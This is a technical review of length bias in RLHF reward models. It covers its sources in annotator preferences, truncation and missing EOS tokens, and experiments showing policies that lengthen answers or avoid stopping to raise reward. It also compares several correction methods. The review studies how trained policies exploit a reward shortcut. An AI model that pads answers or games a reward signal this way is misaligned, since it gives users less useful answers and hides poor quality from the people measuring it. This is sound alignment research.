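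Hu and colleagues separate these cases by splitting quality into two parts. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer and tends to grow with length. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness and consistency, which don't depend on length. To test the split, they had GPT-4 write answers under different instructions and judge them against its ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. Repeating the ordinary answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%.

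They also asked GPT-4 for answers in five ranges of length. The win rate rose with length and then dropped:

| Average length of answer | 146 words | 355 words | 541 words | 708 words | 913 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against ordinary answers (average 364 words) | 20.7% | 47.3% | 62.6% | 71.2% | 67.0% |

GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers here, so the curve may partly reflect its own preferences. But in a separate test with 25 human judges, detailed answers won 61.6% of comparisons with ordinary ones, while concise answers won only 10.8%. A reward model that scores detailed answers higher therefore often matches human preferences. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that users sometimes explicitly ask for longer answers, and leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length.

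The shortcut arises when the model rewards length without the information. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. A reward model scored the correct description 4.48. A version that wrongly named quantum entanglement scored 4.47, and the same wrong version with an extra clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" scored 4.66. The extra clause raised the score by 0.19, while the factual error lowered it by only 0.01.

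### Good overall accuracy can hide the shortcut

Split accuracy reports a reward model's accuracy separately for pairs whose preferred answer is the longer one, $A_L$, and pairs whose preferred answer is the shorter one, $A_S$. If $q$ is the share of pairs in which annotators preferred the longer answer, overall accuracy is

$$A = q\,A_L + (1-q)\,A_S.$$

In a constructed test set of 1,000 pairs, annotators preferred the longer answer in 600 and the shorter one in 400. Two reward models each rank 720 pairs correctly:

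| | Model A | Model B | Always pick the longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred (600 pairs) | 570 correct (95%) | 432 correct (72%) | 600 correct (100%) |
| Shorter answer preferred (400 pairs) | 150 correct (37.5%) | 288 correct (72%) | 0 correct (0%) |
| Overall accuracy | 72% | 72% | 60% |
| Pairs in which it picks the longer answer | 820 | 544 | 1,000 |

Model A is right less than half the time on pairs where annotators preferred the shorter answer. It picks the longer answer in 820 pairs, although annotators preferred the longer one in only 600. If the proportions in the test set were reversed, so that annotators preferred the shorter answer in 60% of pairs, model A's overall accuracy would fall to 60.5%, while model B's would stay at 72%.

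A gap between the two accuracies doesn't by itself prove that a model is wrong to use length. Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally correct answers 70% of the time, and nothing in the text predicts the exceptions. A model then does best by always choosing the longer answer, which makes it 100% accurate on pairs where annotators chose the longer answer and 0% accurate on the rest. To find out whether a model overvalues length, developers need pairs in which they know, for reasons other than length, which answer is better.

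*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's choices with human choices on Anthropic's dialogue data. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they preferred the longer answer, but much less often when they preferred the shorter one. On the paper's measure of this bias, where 0 means equal treatment, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. Both models acted as judges and were not trained as reward models, but developers who use such judges to label preference pairs pass the bias on to the reward model.

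Liu and colleagues built pairs in which the incorrect answer has the more attractive style, because it is longer or uses Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. A leading reward model from Skywork chose the correct answer in only 46.6% of these pairs. The test doesn't isolate length, since some pairs also differ in formatting. *BiasReducer* (2026) applies a similar idea to real votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Its test set contains cases where the person's choice conflicts with length or formatting.

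### A length limit changes the difference the model reads

These tests compare answers at their full length, but the reward model may have trained on shortened ones. Suppose that a prompt has 200 tokens, the preferred answer 1,400 and the rejected answer 600, with a limit of 1,024 tokens for prompt and answer together. Right truncation leaves 824 tokens of the preferred answer and all 600 of the rejected one. The gap shrinks from 800 tokens to 224, and the longer answer is left unfinished. Other pairs with the same prompt length change by different amounts:

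| Stored answers | Answers after truncation | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 and 600 | 824 and 600 | 800 | 224 |
| 1,400 and 1,000 | 824 and 824 | 400 | 0 |
| 700 and 600 | 700 and 600 | 100 | 100 |

Truncation shrinks the length gap but leaves the label unchanged, which can make the model's preference for length steeper. If annotators chose the longer answer in 65% of pairs like the first one, and length was the only difference, the longer answer's score advantage is $\log(0.65/0.35)$, or about 0.62. That is 0.08 per 100 tokens over the original 800-token gap, but 0.28 per 100 over the remaining 224 tokens, about 3.6 times as much. A policy that added 300 tokens to an answer would gain about 0.8 at the steeper rate and 0.2 at the original one.

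The model could also attribute the advantage to the broken ending. If $w$ is the bonus per 100 tokens and $t$ the bonus for an unfinished answer, these pairs determine only the sum:

$$2.24\,w + t = 0.62.$$

Any combination that satisfies the equation fits the truncated pairs equally well. Pairs that the software did not truncate can determine which combination the model learns. If the model learns from them a bonus of 0.08 per 100 tokens, length explains 0.17 of the 0.62, and the remaining 0.45 becomes a bonus for stopping mid-sentence.

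Dropping over-long pairs, as TRL's reward trainer does by default, avoids both effects but can still distort what the model learns about length. Pairs with the largest length gaps usually contain a very long answer, so the filter removes many of them. According to *Cheems*, these are the pairs in which people start to prefer the shorter answer. The remaining pairs would mostly have moderate gaps, where people tend to prefer the longer answer, so the model would have few examples of answers that are too long.

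### How answers grow during policy training

Earlier researchers noticed that answers get longer during RLHF but largely dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues examined how much of RLHF's apparent improvement came from length. They trained reward models and policies from LLaMA-7B on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD.

To separate length from other improvements, they sorted answers into groups by length, each covering 20 tokens, and compared average scores within each group before and after policy training. Any gain within a group must come from something other than length. They then averaged these gains, giving more weight to groups with more answers:

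| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer before and after training | 100 → 230 tokens | 203 → 257 tokens | 59 → 94 tokens |
| Total gain in score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in score came from longer answers. This estimate is somewhat uncertain because the policy's answers had become so long that few fell into the same length groups as the original ones. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which kept the lengths closer together. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

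Stack's answers could not get much longer because the software stopped them at 256 tokens, so its higher share doesn't necessarily mean that its reward model favored length less. Singhal and colleagues report that without a limit, the trained policy tended to keep writing indefinitely.

A small skew in the labels can cause this much growth because the policy is trained to get high scores, while annotators only chose between two given answers. On WebGPT, annotators preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time. If the reward model turns that preference into a bonus of 0.23, a policy choosing between two otherwise equal answers scores higher by picking the longer one every time. Once it has learned to write longer answers, the same bonus applies to answers that are longer still. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which reviews later studies, likewise describes policy training as dramatically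 amplifying a slight skew in the data.

### A policy trained on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that measures only length:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

The reward is highest when the answer has exactly $L$ tokens. The target $L$ was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With the WebGPT target, an answer of 100 tokens earns 0.64 and one of 156 earns 1. The baseline for comparison took eight answers from the original policy and kept the longest.

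Language models from OpenAI, acting as simulated annotators, compared the results with ordinary answers from the original policy. The table shows win rates, with average lengths in tokens in brackets:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with the reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Policy trained on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
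| Longest of eight original answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |
| Length alone, no penalty for changing the policy | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |

The policy trained on length alone did about as well as the one trained with a reward model. A preference for long answers among the simulated annotators can't fully explain this, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers were longer than those of the length-trained policy but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting policy matters. The easiest way to add tokens is to repeat text, which the starting policy would rarely do, so the penalty may lead the policy to add useful description instead. Removing the penalty lowered the win rate on WebGPT and RLCD, as expected under this explanation.

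The experiment is therefore more informative about the reward models than about length. Training on length improved answers by this measure, but reward models trained on thousands of human or automatic preferences produced almost no improvement beyond that.

### Why the reward model learned length

The reward models ranked only 61.5% of held-out pairs correctly on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. Their scores followed length much more closely. Singhal and colleagues generated eight answers to each prompt and calculated the correlation between their scores and lengths, where 1 means scores rise exactly in line with length. The correlation averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

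To find out why, they trained each reward model for five passes through the data and averaged each pair's margin over the last four. Most margins stayed close to zero, so the models had learned little from most pairs. They then grouped the pairs by average margin and checked how often annotators had preferred the longer answer in each group. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in pairs the model got confidently right, and the shorter one in pairs it got confidently wrong.

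Singhal and colleagues conclude that a small set of easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, may have an outsized influence on training. The gradient in the first section may explain how. When margins are near zero, every pair has about the same influence on the update. Updates largely cancel for features that help in one pair and mislead in another, but a feature that points the same way in 56 of every 100 pairs keeps gaining weight. Their measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a model that relied on length for any other reason would produce the same pattern.

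A reward model's preference for long answers can't come only from the preferred answer being the longer one more often in the training data. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the RLCD data so that the preferred answer was equally often the longer and the shorter one, the correlation between score and length barely fell, from 0.67 to 0.62. This suggests that the model rewarded other features that tend to come with length, such as detail or a helpful tone. On WebGPT, the same change removed the correlation, but accuracy dropped to 52.6%, close to guessing.

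The scores of a reward model trained to judge harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, and the policy trained with it didn't write longer answers. Singhal and colleagues point out that a short refusal is often the safest answer. The preference for length therefore depends on which answers are labeled as better and isn't built into the method.

### Later evidence on growing answers

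Other researchers soon found the same pattern in different data. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless pairs and found that scores rose strongly with length. Hu and colleagues tested ten reward models, and all ten gave GPT-4's detailed answers the highest average score and its concise answers the lowest, with its ordinary answers in between. Human judges ranked the answers in the same order, so this result alone doesn't show that the models were wrong.

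DPO also lengthens answers. Singhal and colleagues saw average length rise from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. Hu and colleagues measured how much of DPO's benefit remains when length is controlled. They compared three sizes of the Tülu 2 model before and after DPO, once against AlpacaEval's usual reference answers and once against reference answers of similar length to the model's own:

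| Model size | Increase in answer length | Gain in win rate, usual references | Gain in win rate, references of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39% | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13 billion | 44% | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70 billion | 45% | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Between two-thirds and five-sixths of the improvement remained, much more than the 2% that Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT, although they measured reward scores under PPO and Hu and colleagues measured a judge's choices after DPO. Preference training can evidently teach a policy more than length, at least with better data and models than Singhal and colleagues used.

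Answers can also grow longer without preference pairs. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2026 study in which the reward came from a checklist of criteria for each prompt. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers to the same prompt met more of them. Criteria that require something to be absent showed no such link. The policy learned to write longer answers because they have more chances to include what the checklist requires.

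### Newer models that penalise verbose answers

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length from their training data, and some reward models are now biased towards short answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on the GSM8K word problems. One is an older model that OpenAssistant, an open-source project, built on the language model DeBERTa. The others are recent, highly ranked models, three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI.

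For each problem, the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write many solutions, then selected one correct and one incorrect. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be at least two to three times as long, with more explanation but the same answer. The rewritten solutions averaged 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the longer rewrite.

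The table shows how often each model did so. The arrows show the effect of an intervention on the model's internal state, described below.

| Reward model | Correct solution of ordinary length | Correct solution made verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
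| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct from incorrect solutions of similar length. It scored 83.7% when the correct solution was verbose because it chose the longer text, not because it was skilled in mathematics. All four newer models could judge the solutions, but they scored 7.5 to 25 percentage points lower when the correct one was verbose. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to training data curated to remove the preference for long answers, though they did not retrain the models to check.

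A small model wrote the verbose solutions and may have introduced mistakes or confusing steps that deserve a lower score. The test includes no verbose incorrect solutions, so it can't show whether the models would lower their scores by the same amount. The verbose solutions average 477 words, so many would exceed a 512-token limit, and scoring code with such a limit would have scored only their beginnings. Still, each rewritten solution was meant to keep the right answer, and it is hard to justify a penalty large enough to place it below a wrong one.

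### Removing the length direction

To test whether something like length was responsible, Fein and colleagues changed the models' internal states. At the scoring position, the model's state is a list of numbers, $h$, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. They averaged the states for verbose solutions, subtracted the average for ordinary correct ones, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that points from ordinary to verbose solutions. They then removed each state's component along that direction:

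$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p.$$

If the score is a weighted sum $v^\top h$, as in the third section, the new score is

$$v^\top h_{\text{new}} = v^\top h - (p^\top h)(v^\top p).$$

The term $p^\top h$ measures the answer's verbosity as the model represents it, and $v^\top p$ is the weight of that measure in the score. The intervention lowers the scores of verbose answers if this weight is positive and raises them if it is negative, so the same procedure can correct a bias in either direction.

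The difference between the verbose and ordinary cases fell from 34.2 percentage points to 0.8 for DeBERTa, and from 25.0 to 6.4 for the Allen Institute's model. The newer models' accuracy on ordinary solutions changed by less than one point, so the intervention didn't simply make them less accurate overall. Changing this one part of the internal state changed the preference, which is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation between score and length.

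The direction may capture more than length, since the verbose solutions also differ in style and amount of explanation. Removing it also doesn't always remove all of a model's information about verbosity. After the researchers removed one direction from the Allen Institute's model, a simple classifier could no longer separate verbose from ordinary solutions better than chance, but it still could with the smallest Skywork model. The experiment doesn't show how training gave these models their bias, because all five were already trained.

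### The sign depends on the task

A model that penalizes verbose mathematics can still tend to score longer answers higher across a wider mix of prompts. On RewardBench2, a collection of varied prompts and answers, the correlation between score and length was between 0.27 and 0.47 for the four newer models, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures pool answers to different prompts, so they may partly reflect that some kinds of prompt get both longer answers and higher scores.

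Comparing answers to the same prompt avoids this problem. Fein and colleagues did so with 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts:

| Reward model | Correlation between score and length within a prompt |
|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 |

The three Skywork models give slightly higher scores to longer answers on these general prompts but penalise verbose solutions on GSM8K, so measuring only one would mislead a developer about the other. All five values are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found with a similar measure in 2023, although the prompts and the policies that wrote the answers differed.

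### Annotators or processing

The evidence that annotators are a source of length bias is fairly direct. The dataset surveys measure the length of stored answers before the reward model's length limit can affect them, and the human studies found a preference for longer answers with no reward model involved. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), whose training data was built in-house, also describes a human preference for longer, well-structured answers. In RLCD, however, the labels come from the prompts that produced the answers rather than from annotators, so its length skew reflects how a language model writes when asked for good or bad answers.

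RLCD also shows that length bias can arise with little or no truncation. Its answers average 45 tokens, so few should come near a typical limit unless the preceding conversation is very long, yet the correlation between score and length was 0.67. Stack's answers are five times as long on average, but its correlation was lower. If truncation were the main cause, Stack would probably have the higher correlation, though the datasets differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

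Unequal input processing may have contributed to the growth of the policy's answers. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues limited answers to 156 tokens during policy training and 256 during testing, and the tested answers averaged 230 tokens. Many training answers therefore probably reached the limit without an EOS token. If the reward model scored such answers too highly, as the third section describes, the policy would have learned to avoid stopping. A simple preference for length would produce the same result, and the two explanations can't be told apart from the published figures.

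*Long-form RewardBench* (2026) comes closest to testing the effect of length in training. It divided 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by answer length and trained separate models on each. For reward models that output a score, the length of the training answers made little difference to accuracy on long texts. This suggests that filtering out long pairs may reduce accuracy less than expected. But a length bias can be missed when only overall accuracy is measured, and the experiment varied which answers the models trained on but did not truncate any.

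No published study appears to separate the length bias that comes from annotators and answer sources from the bias that input processing adds. Hu and colleagues attribute length bias to human labelling without testing the processing, and Fein and colleagues examined only finished models. Separating the two would require training on the same pairs and labels twice, once with whole answers and once with a length limit, and comparing split accuracy on complete answers. For now, annotators and answer sources are the better-supported explanation for the bias in datasets of short answers. In datasets where many answers exceed the limit, nobody knows how much of the measured bias the software added.

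## Correcting length bias without discarding useful detail

Corrections for length bias adjust the relation between score and length, regardless of its cause. If truncation or a missing EOS token caused part of that relation, a correction can remove the measured bias but leave the fault in the model. Developers should therefore fix the processing, retrain the reward model and measure the bias again before applying a correction.

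### A penalty that hides a truncation fault

Take again the constructed pairs in which a length limit cut the longer answer from 1,400 tokens to 824, while the other answer had 600. The longer answer's advantage of 0.62 consisted of 0.17 for length, at 0.08 per 100 tokens, and 0.45 for its broken ending. A developer who looks only at scores and lengths attributes all of it to length and subtracts 0.28 per 100 tokens from every score. The table shows what happens to three pairs of equally good answers:

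| First answer and second answer | First answer's advantage before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 824 tokens, cut off; 600 tokens, finished | 0.62 | 0 |
| 300 tokens, cut off; 300 tokens, finished | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 500 tokens, finished; 300 tokens, finished | 0.16 | −0.40 |

The length penalty removes the bias from the pairs the developer measured. But it lowers the scores of two equally long answers by the same amount, so it doesn't remove the bonus for stopping mid-sentence. The model still gives the unfinished answer a 61% chance of beating a complete one of the same length. The penalty is also more than three times the real effect of length, so it creates a bias against complete long answers.

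If the developer raises the limit and retrains on whole answers, the training data will have no broken endings to reward, and only the 0.08 per 100 tokens will remain to correct. Changing the loader without retraining would not be enough, because the trained model would still apply the bonus.

### Balancing the training pairs

A real length effect can be corrected earliest in the data. Suppose annotators preferred the longer answer in 600 of 1,000 pairs and the shorter one in 400. Dropping 200 of the 600 makes length useless as a predictor. Giving each of the 600 a weight of two-thirds in the loss does the same but keeps more information, with an effective sample size of about 960 pairs, compared with 800 after dropping.

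Even if the preferred answer is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, preferred answers will still be longer on average if the gap is 300 tokens in the first group and only 50 in the second. Developers can avoid this by balancing the counts within each range of length differences. They should do this after applying any length filter, since removing long pairs can upset the balance.

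Balancing has not worked well. Singhal and colleagues tried it along with other changes to the training data, such as adding pairs whose rejected answer was a good answer to a different prompt. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that each of these attempts either lowered the reward model's accuracy or left a considerable correlation with length. One reason may be that balancing gives extra weight to pairs in which the shorter answer won. If annotators usually chose the longer answer for its detail, the winner in those pairs was often the less detailed answer, so the model also learns to value detail less.

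### A second model that absorbs the shortcut

Another approach keeps all the pairs and trains a separate model to absorb the length bias. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen and colleagues train two reward models together, a main expert with 7 billion parameters and a bias expert with 560 million, and later discard the bias expert. The bias expert is meant to learn only the shortcut of scoring answers by length, although it never receives the length as a number. Shen and colleagues rely on its small size and higher learning rate, which favour simple patterns, and add random noise to its input so that the meaning of the text is harder to recover than its length.

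The method is called a product of experts because it multiplies the two models' outputs. In a slightly simplified form, using the strengths $p = e^{r}$ from the first section,

$$p(x,y) \propto p_{\text{main}}(x,y)\; p_{\text{bias}}(x,y).$$

Multiplying the experts' strengths adds their scores, so the margin in the loss is $m_{\text{main}} + m_{\text{bias}}$, and the factor $1 - \sigma(m_{\text{main}} + m_{\text{bias}})$ scales the update to the main expert. Suppose the main expert scores both answers equally and the bias expert scores the longer one 1.5 higher. The factor is then 0.18 if annotators preferred the longer answer and 0.82 if they preferred the shorter one, whereas an ordinary reward model would have a factor of 0.5 in both cases. The main expert therefore learns mostly from pairs in which the bias expert favors the answer that annotators rejected.

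The correlation between score and length fell from 0.39 to 0.24 for a main expert based on the language model BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for one based on LLaMA. In one test, policy training raised the average answer length from 513 to 689 with an ordinary reward model and to 586 with the main expert. (The unit is probably characters, because the software stopped answers at 512 tokens.) People gave the policy trained with the main expert a 57% win rate against the other, with each tie counted as half a win.

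The bias expert has to stay small because a large one evidently learns some of what makes answers good, and developers lose that when they discard the expert. With 560 million parameters it ranked 56.4% of pairs correctly, but with 7.1 billion it reached 66.7%, almost the same as a main expert of that size. Length alone can't explain the higher figure, since always picking the longer answer would be right about 58% of the time in a test set from the same collection, used in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*.

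### One output for quality and one for length

ODIN uses a single model with two outputs, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length. The Bradley–Terry loss applies to their sum. An additional loss separates them:

$$\bigl|\rho(r^Q, n)\bigr| - \rho(r^L, n).$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\rho$ is the correlation within a batch. The first term pushes the quality output towards zero correlation with length, and the second pushes the length output towards a perfect correlation of 1. A third loss makes the weights of the two outputs perpendicular, so that they use different parts of the model's internal state. Developers discard the length output, $r^L$, when policy training begins.

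Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 22,000 pairs from OpenAssistant. The correlation between the quality score and length fell to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where the preferred answer was longer, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on pairs where it was shorter. These changes are smaller than the near-zero correlation might suggest, and the model still misjudged more than half of the pairs where the preferred answer was shorter. A batch mixes answers to many prompts, so a score can be uncorrelated with length across the batch while still favouring the longer answer within most pairs.

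### Changing the request instead of the answer

Response-conditioned training keeps the answer fixed and varies the length that the prompt asks for. Suppose an answer has 200 words. One version of the prompt asks for at most 250 words and the other for at most 150. The 250-word version is labelled as preferred because the answer meets its limit. Any bonus for the answer's length is the same in both versions and cancels out, so the model can lower the loss only by comparing the answer's length with the requested limit.

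Unlike the other methods, this one treats length as something users may want. Its weakness is that a length bonus learned from ordinary pairs may remain unchanged for prompts that don't mention length. The two branches also use different prompts on purpose, so any check for matching prompts has to exempt them, and left truncation could delete the words that distinguish them.

### Fitting a curve to the bias

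A correlation of zero rules out only a straight-line relation. Zhao and colleagues, in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore let a small network find the shape. They first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. The small network then receives nothing but the answer's length and learns an output $f(n)$ that follows the scores as closely as possible. Finally, the reward model trains further on

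$$L_{\text{BT}} + \bigl|\rho(r, f(n))\bigr|,$$

where $L_{\text{BT}}$ is the Bradley–Terry loss. The two models take turns every eight steps, so the curve follows the reward model as it changes.

The fitted curve rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then became much flatter and in some cases fell slightly. A length limit probably didn't cause this flattening, since 100 tokens is far below any usual limit. A limit could flatten a curve in the same way because the model receives nothing past it.

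Zhao and colleagues compared the method with a fixed length penalty and their own version of ODIN:

| Reward model | Qwen, 7B: all pairs | Longer preferred | Shorter preferred | Gemma, 9B: all pairs | Longer preferred | Shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
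| Bias fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

Bias fitting brought the two accuracies closest together while barely lowering overall accuracy. Accuracy fell by 7 to 12 points on pairs where annotators preferred the longer answer, but the table can't show how many of those judgements were based on length alone and how many on detail. The method also requires a longer training run with two models.

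### Correcting scores after training

Calibration leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, estimate $b(n)$, the average score of answers with length $n$, and remove it from the margin:

$$m^{*} = m - \bigl[b(n_c) - b(n_r)\bigr].$$

Here $n_c$ and $n_r$ are the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. Locally weighted regression estimates $b$ by fitting short straight lines to the scores of answers of similar length. It needs no labels and handles 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one processor.

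A constructed example shows why the lines have to be short. Suppose a reward model's average scores follow a curve like the one that Zhao and colleagues found. The best single straight line through them starts at 0.50 and rises by 0.18 per 100 tokens:

| Answer length | Average score | Straight line | Average after subtracting the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 100 tokens | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
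| 200 tokens | 1.1 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 400 tokens | 1.1 | 1.24 | −0.14 |

The values in the last column have zero correlation with length, as they always do after such a fit. But the average 100-token answer now scores 0.71 higher than the average 50-token answer and 0.45 higher than the average 400-token answer. The fitted line removes too little of the length effect among short answers and too much among long ones.

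Answer A has 100 tokens and a score of 1.3, and answer B has 400 tokens and a score of 1.6. Subtracting the line's prediction for each length gives A $1.3 - 0.69 = 0.61$ and B $1.6 - 1.24 = 0.36$, so A wins. Subtracting the actual averages gives A $1.3 - 1.0 = 0.3$ and B $1.6 - 1.1 = 0.5$, so B wins. B was the better answer for its length, but the straight line penalised it too much because it overestimated the increase in average score from 100 to 400 tokens as 0.55 instead of 0.1.

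Huang, Qiu and colleagues tested 33 reward models on RewardBench. The absolute correlation between score and length averaged 0.29 before correction. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character reduced it to 0.21, and local regression reduced it to 0.02. Combining regression with the penalty raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average, though the worst-affected model lost about one point. They also used corrected scores to choose training pairs for DPO. Compared with training on pairs chosen with uncorrected scores, this raised Llama 3 by about 9.5 points and Gemma 2 by about 7 on AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which statistically removes the effect of length on the judge.

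The fixed penalty was less reliable because reward models use different scales. Deducting 0.001 per character had no useful effect on one reward model's ranking of language models and made another reward model's ranking worse.

### When the overall correlation misleads

Calibrating across many prompts can create a length bias, because the zero of Bradley–Terry scores is arbitrary and can differ between prompts. Suppose answers happen to score around 1 on prompts that need 200 tokens, around 2 on prompts that need 400 and around 3 on prompts that need 600, while length makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. The fitted curve rises by 0.5 per 100 tokens. On a prompt that needs about 400 tokens, calibration then places a 450-token answer 0.5 below an equally good 350-token answer.

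In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues applied the calibration of Huang, Qiu and colleagues to five reward models, four of them current. On AlpacaEval, the overall correlation between score and length shrank from 0.316 to 0.037 on average. Within prompts, however, all four current models ended up favouring shorter answers, three of them with a stronger length preference than they had before calibration. On the GSM8K word problems, all five ended up favouring longer answers. When the corrected scores were used to choose the best of several answers, the length-controlled win rate fell below its starting value for two models and rose for two others. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one model.

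The remedy is to estimate the length effect from several answers to each prompt, after subtracting that prompt's average score and average length, so that differences between prompts don't distort the estimate. For the same reason, Lamparth and colleagues recommend a correction that ignores shifts shared by all answers to a prompt.

Removing a length direction from the model's internal state can also be done after training, but it can leave the overall correlation with length in place. That correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for one of the four newer models that Fein and colleagues tested, and didn't change significantly for the other three. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adjusts selected neurons for five kinds of bias at once, and still compares its results with those of the 0.001 penalty and local regression.

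### A length term in direct preference optimisation

In DPO, the correction has to enter the policy's own loss. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the goal of policy training and subtract $\alpha n$ from the reward, where $\alpha$ is a price per token. Carrying this through the usual derivation of DPO gives

$$L = -\log \sigma\bigl(m_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha n_c - \alpha n_r\bigr).$$

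In this formula, $m_{\text{DPO}}$ is the ordinary DPO margin, which compares how much more likely the policy has become to write each answer since training began. The plus sign before $\alpha n_c$ is correct because a longer preferred answer should raise the margin, and a higher margin means a smaller update. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a gap of 50 tokens, the update factor at the start of training is 0.38 if the preferred answer is longer and 0.62 if it is shorter. The length term works like a hand-written bias expert that is a linear function of length.

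Park and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on two datasets in which preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 80 tokens against 76 in dialogue and 38 against 35 in summaries. Ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With the length term, answers stayed close to their original length. GPT-4 chose them slightly more often on dialogue and slightly less often on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant.

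Ordinary DPO can also keep answers short by holding the policy closer to its starting point. At the same average answer length, the runs with the length term had win rates nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries. Shortening answers through the length term therefore let the policy improve more in other ways.

The reward implied by the DPO policy showed little or no correlation with length on the stored preference pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in that reward on the policy's own answers. A test that used only the stored pairs would have missed the problem, so developers looking for bias in any reward model should also test it on answers the policy generates.

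### Longer answers that say more

The main objection to all these corrections is that some long answers deserve their higher scores. Suppose scores rise by 0.20 per 100 tokens, of which 0.08 reflects useful detail and 0.12 is a bonus for length itself. The corrections are based only on the total of 0.20, so a method that eliminates the rise also removes the 0.08 for useful detail.

The calibration method of Huang, Qiu and colleagues assumes that true quality, averaged over the dataset, is the same at every length. A detailed answer can therefore keep credit only for being better than other answers of similar length. ODIN and bias fitting impose nearly the same condition through their losses, although the Bradley–Terry loss works against it and may preserve part of the useful effect of length. The outcome depends on what the bias expert learns in a product of experts, and on the chosen value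 of $\alpha$ with the DPO term.

Most of the published evaluations could not have noticed a loss of detail:

- In the human study of ODIN, eight students compared answers of similar length under a guideline that listed "Efficiency and Brevity" among its criteria. They preferred ODIN's policies to those trained with a length penalty, but matching the lengths removed any chance to credit a longer answer for saying more.
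- The length-controlled win rate discounts whatever the judge attributes to length, including detail that comes with it.
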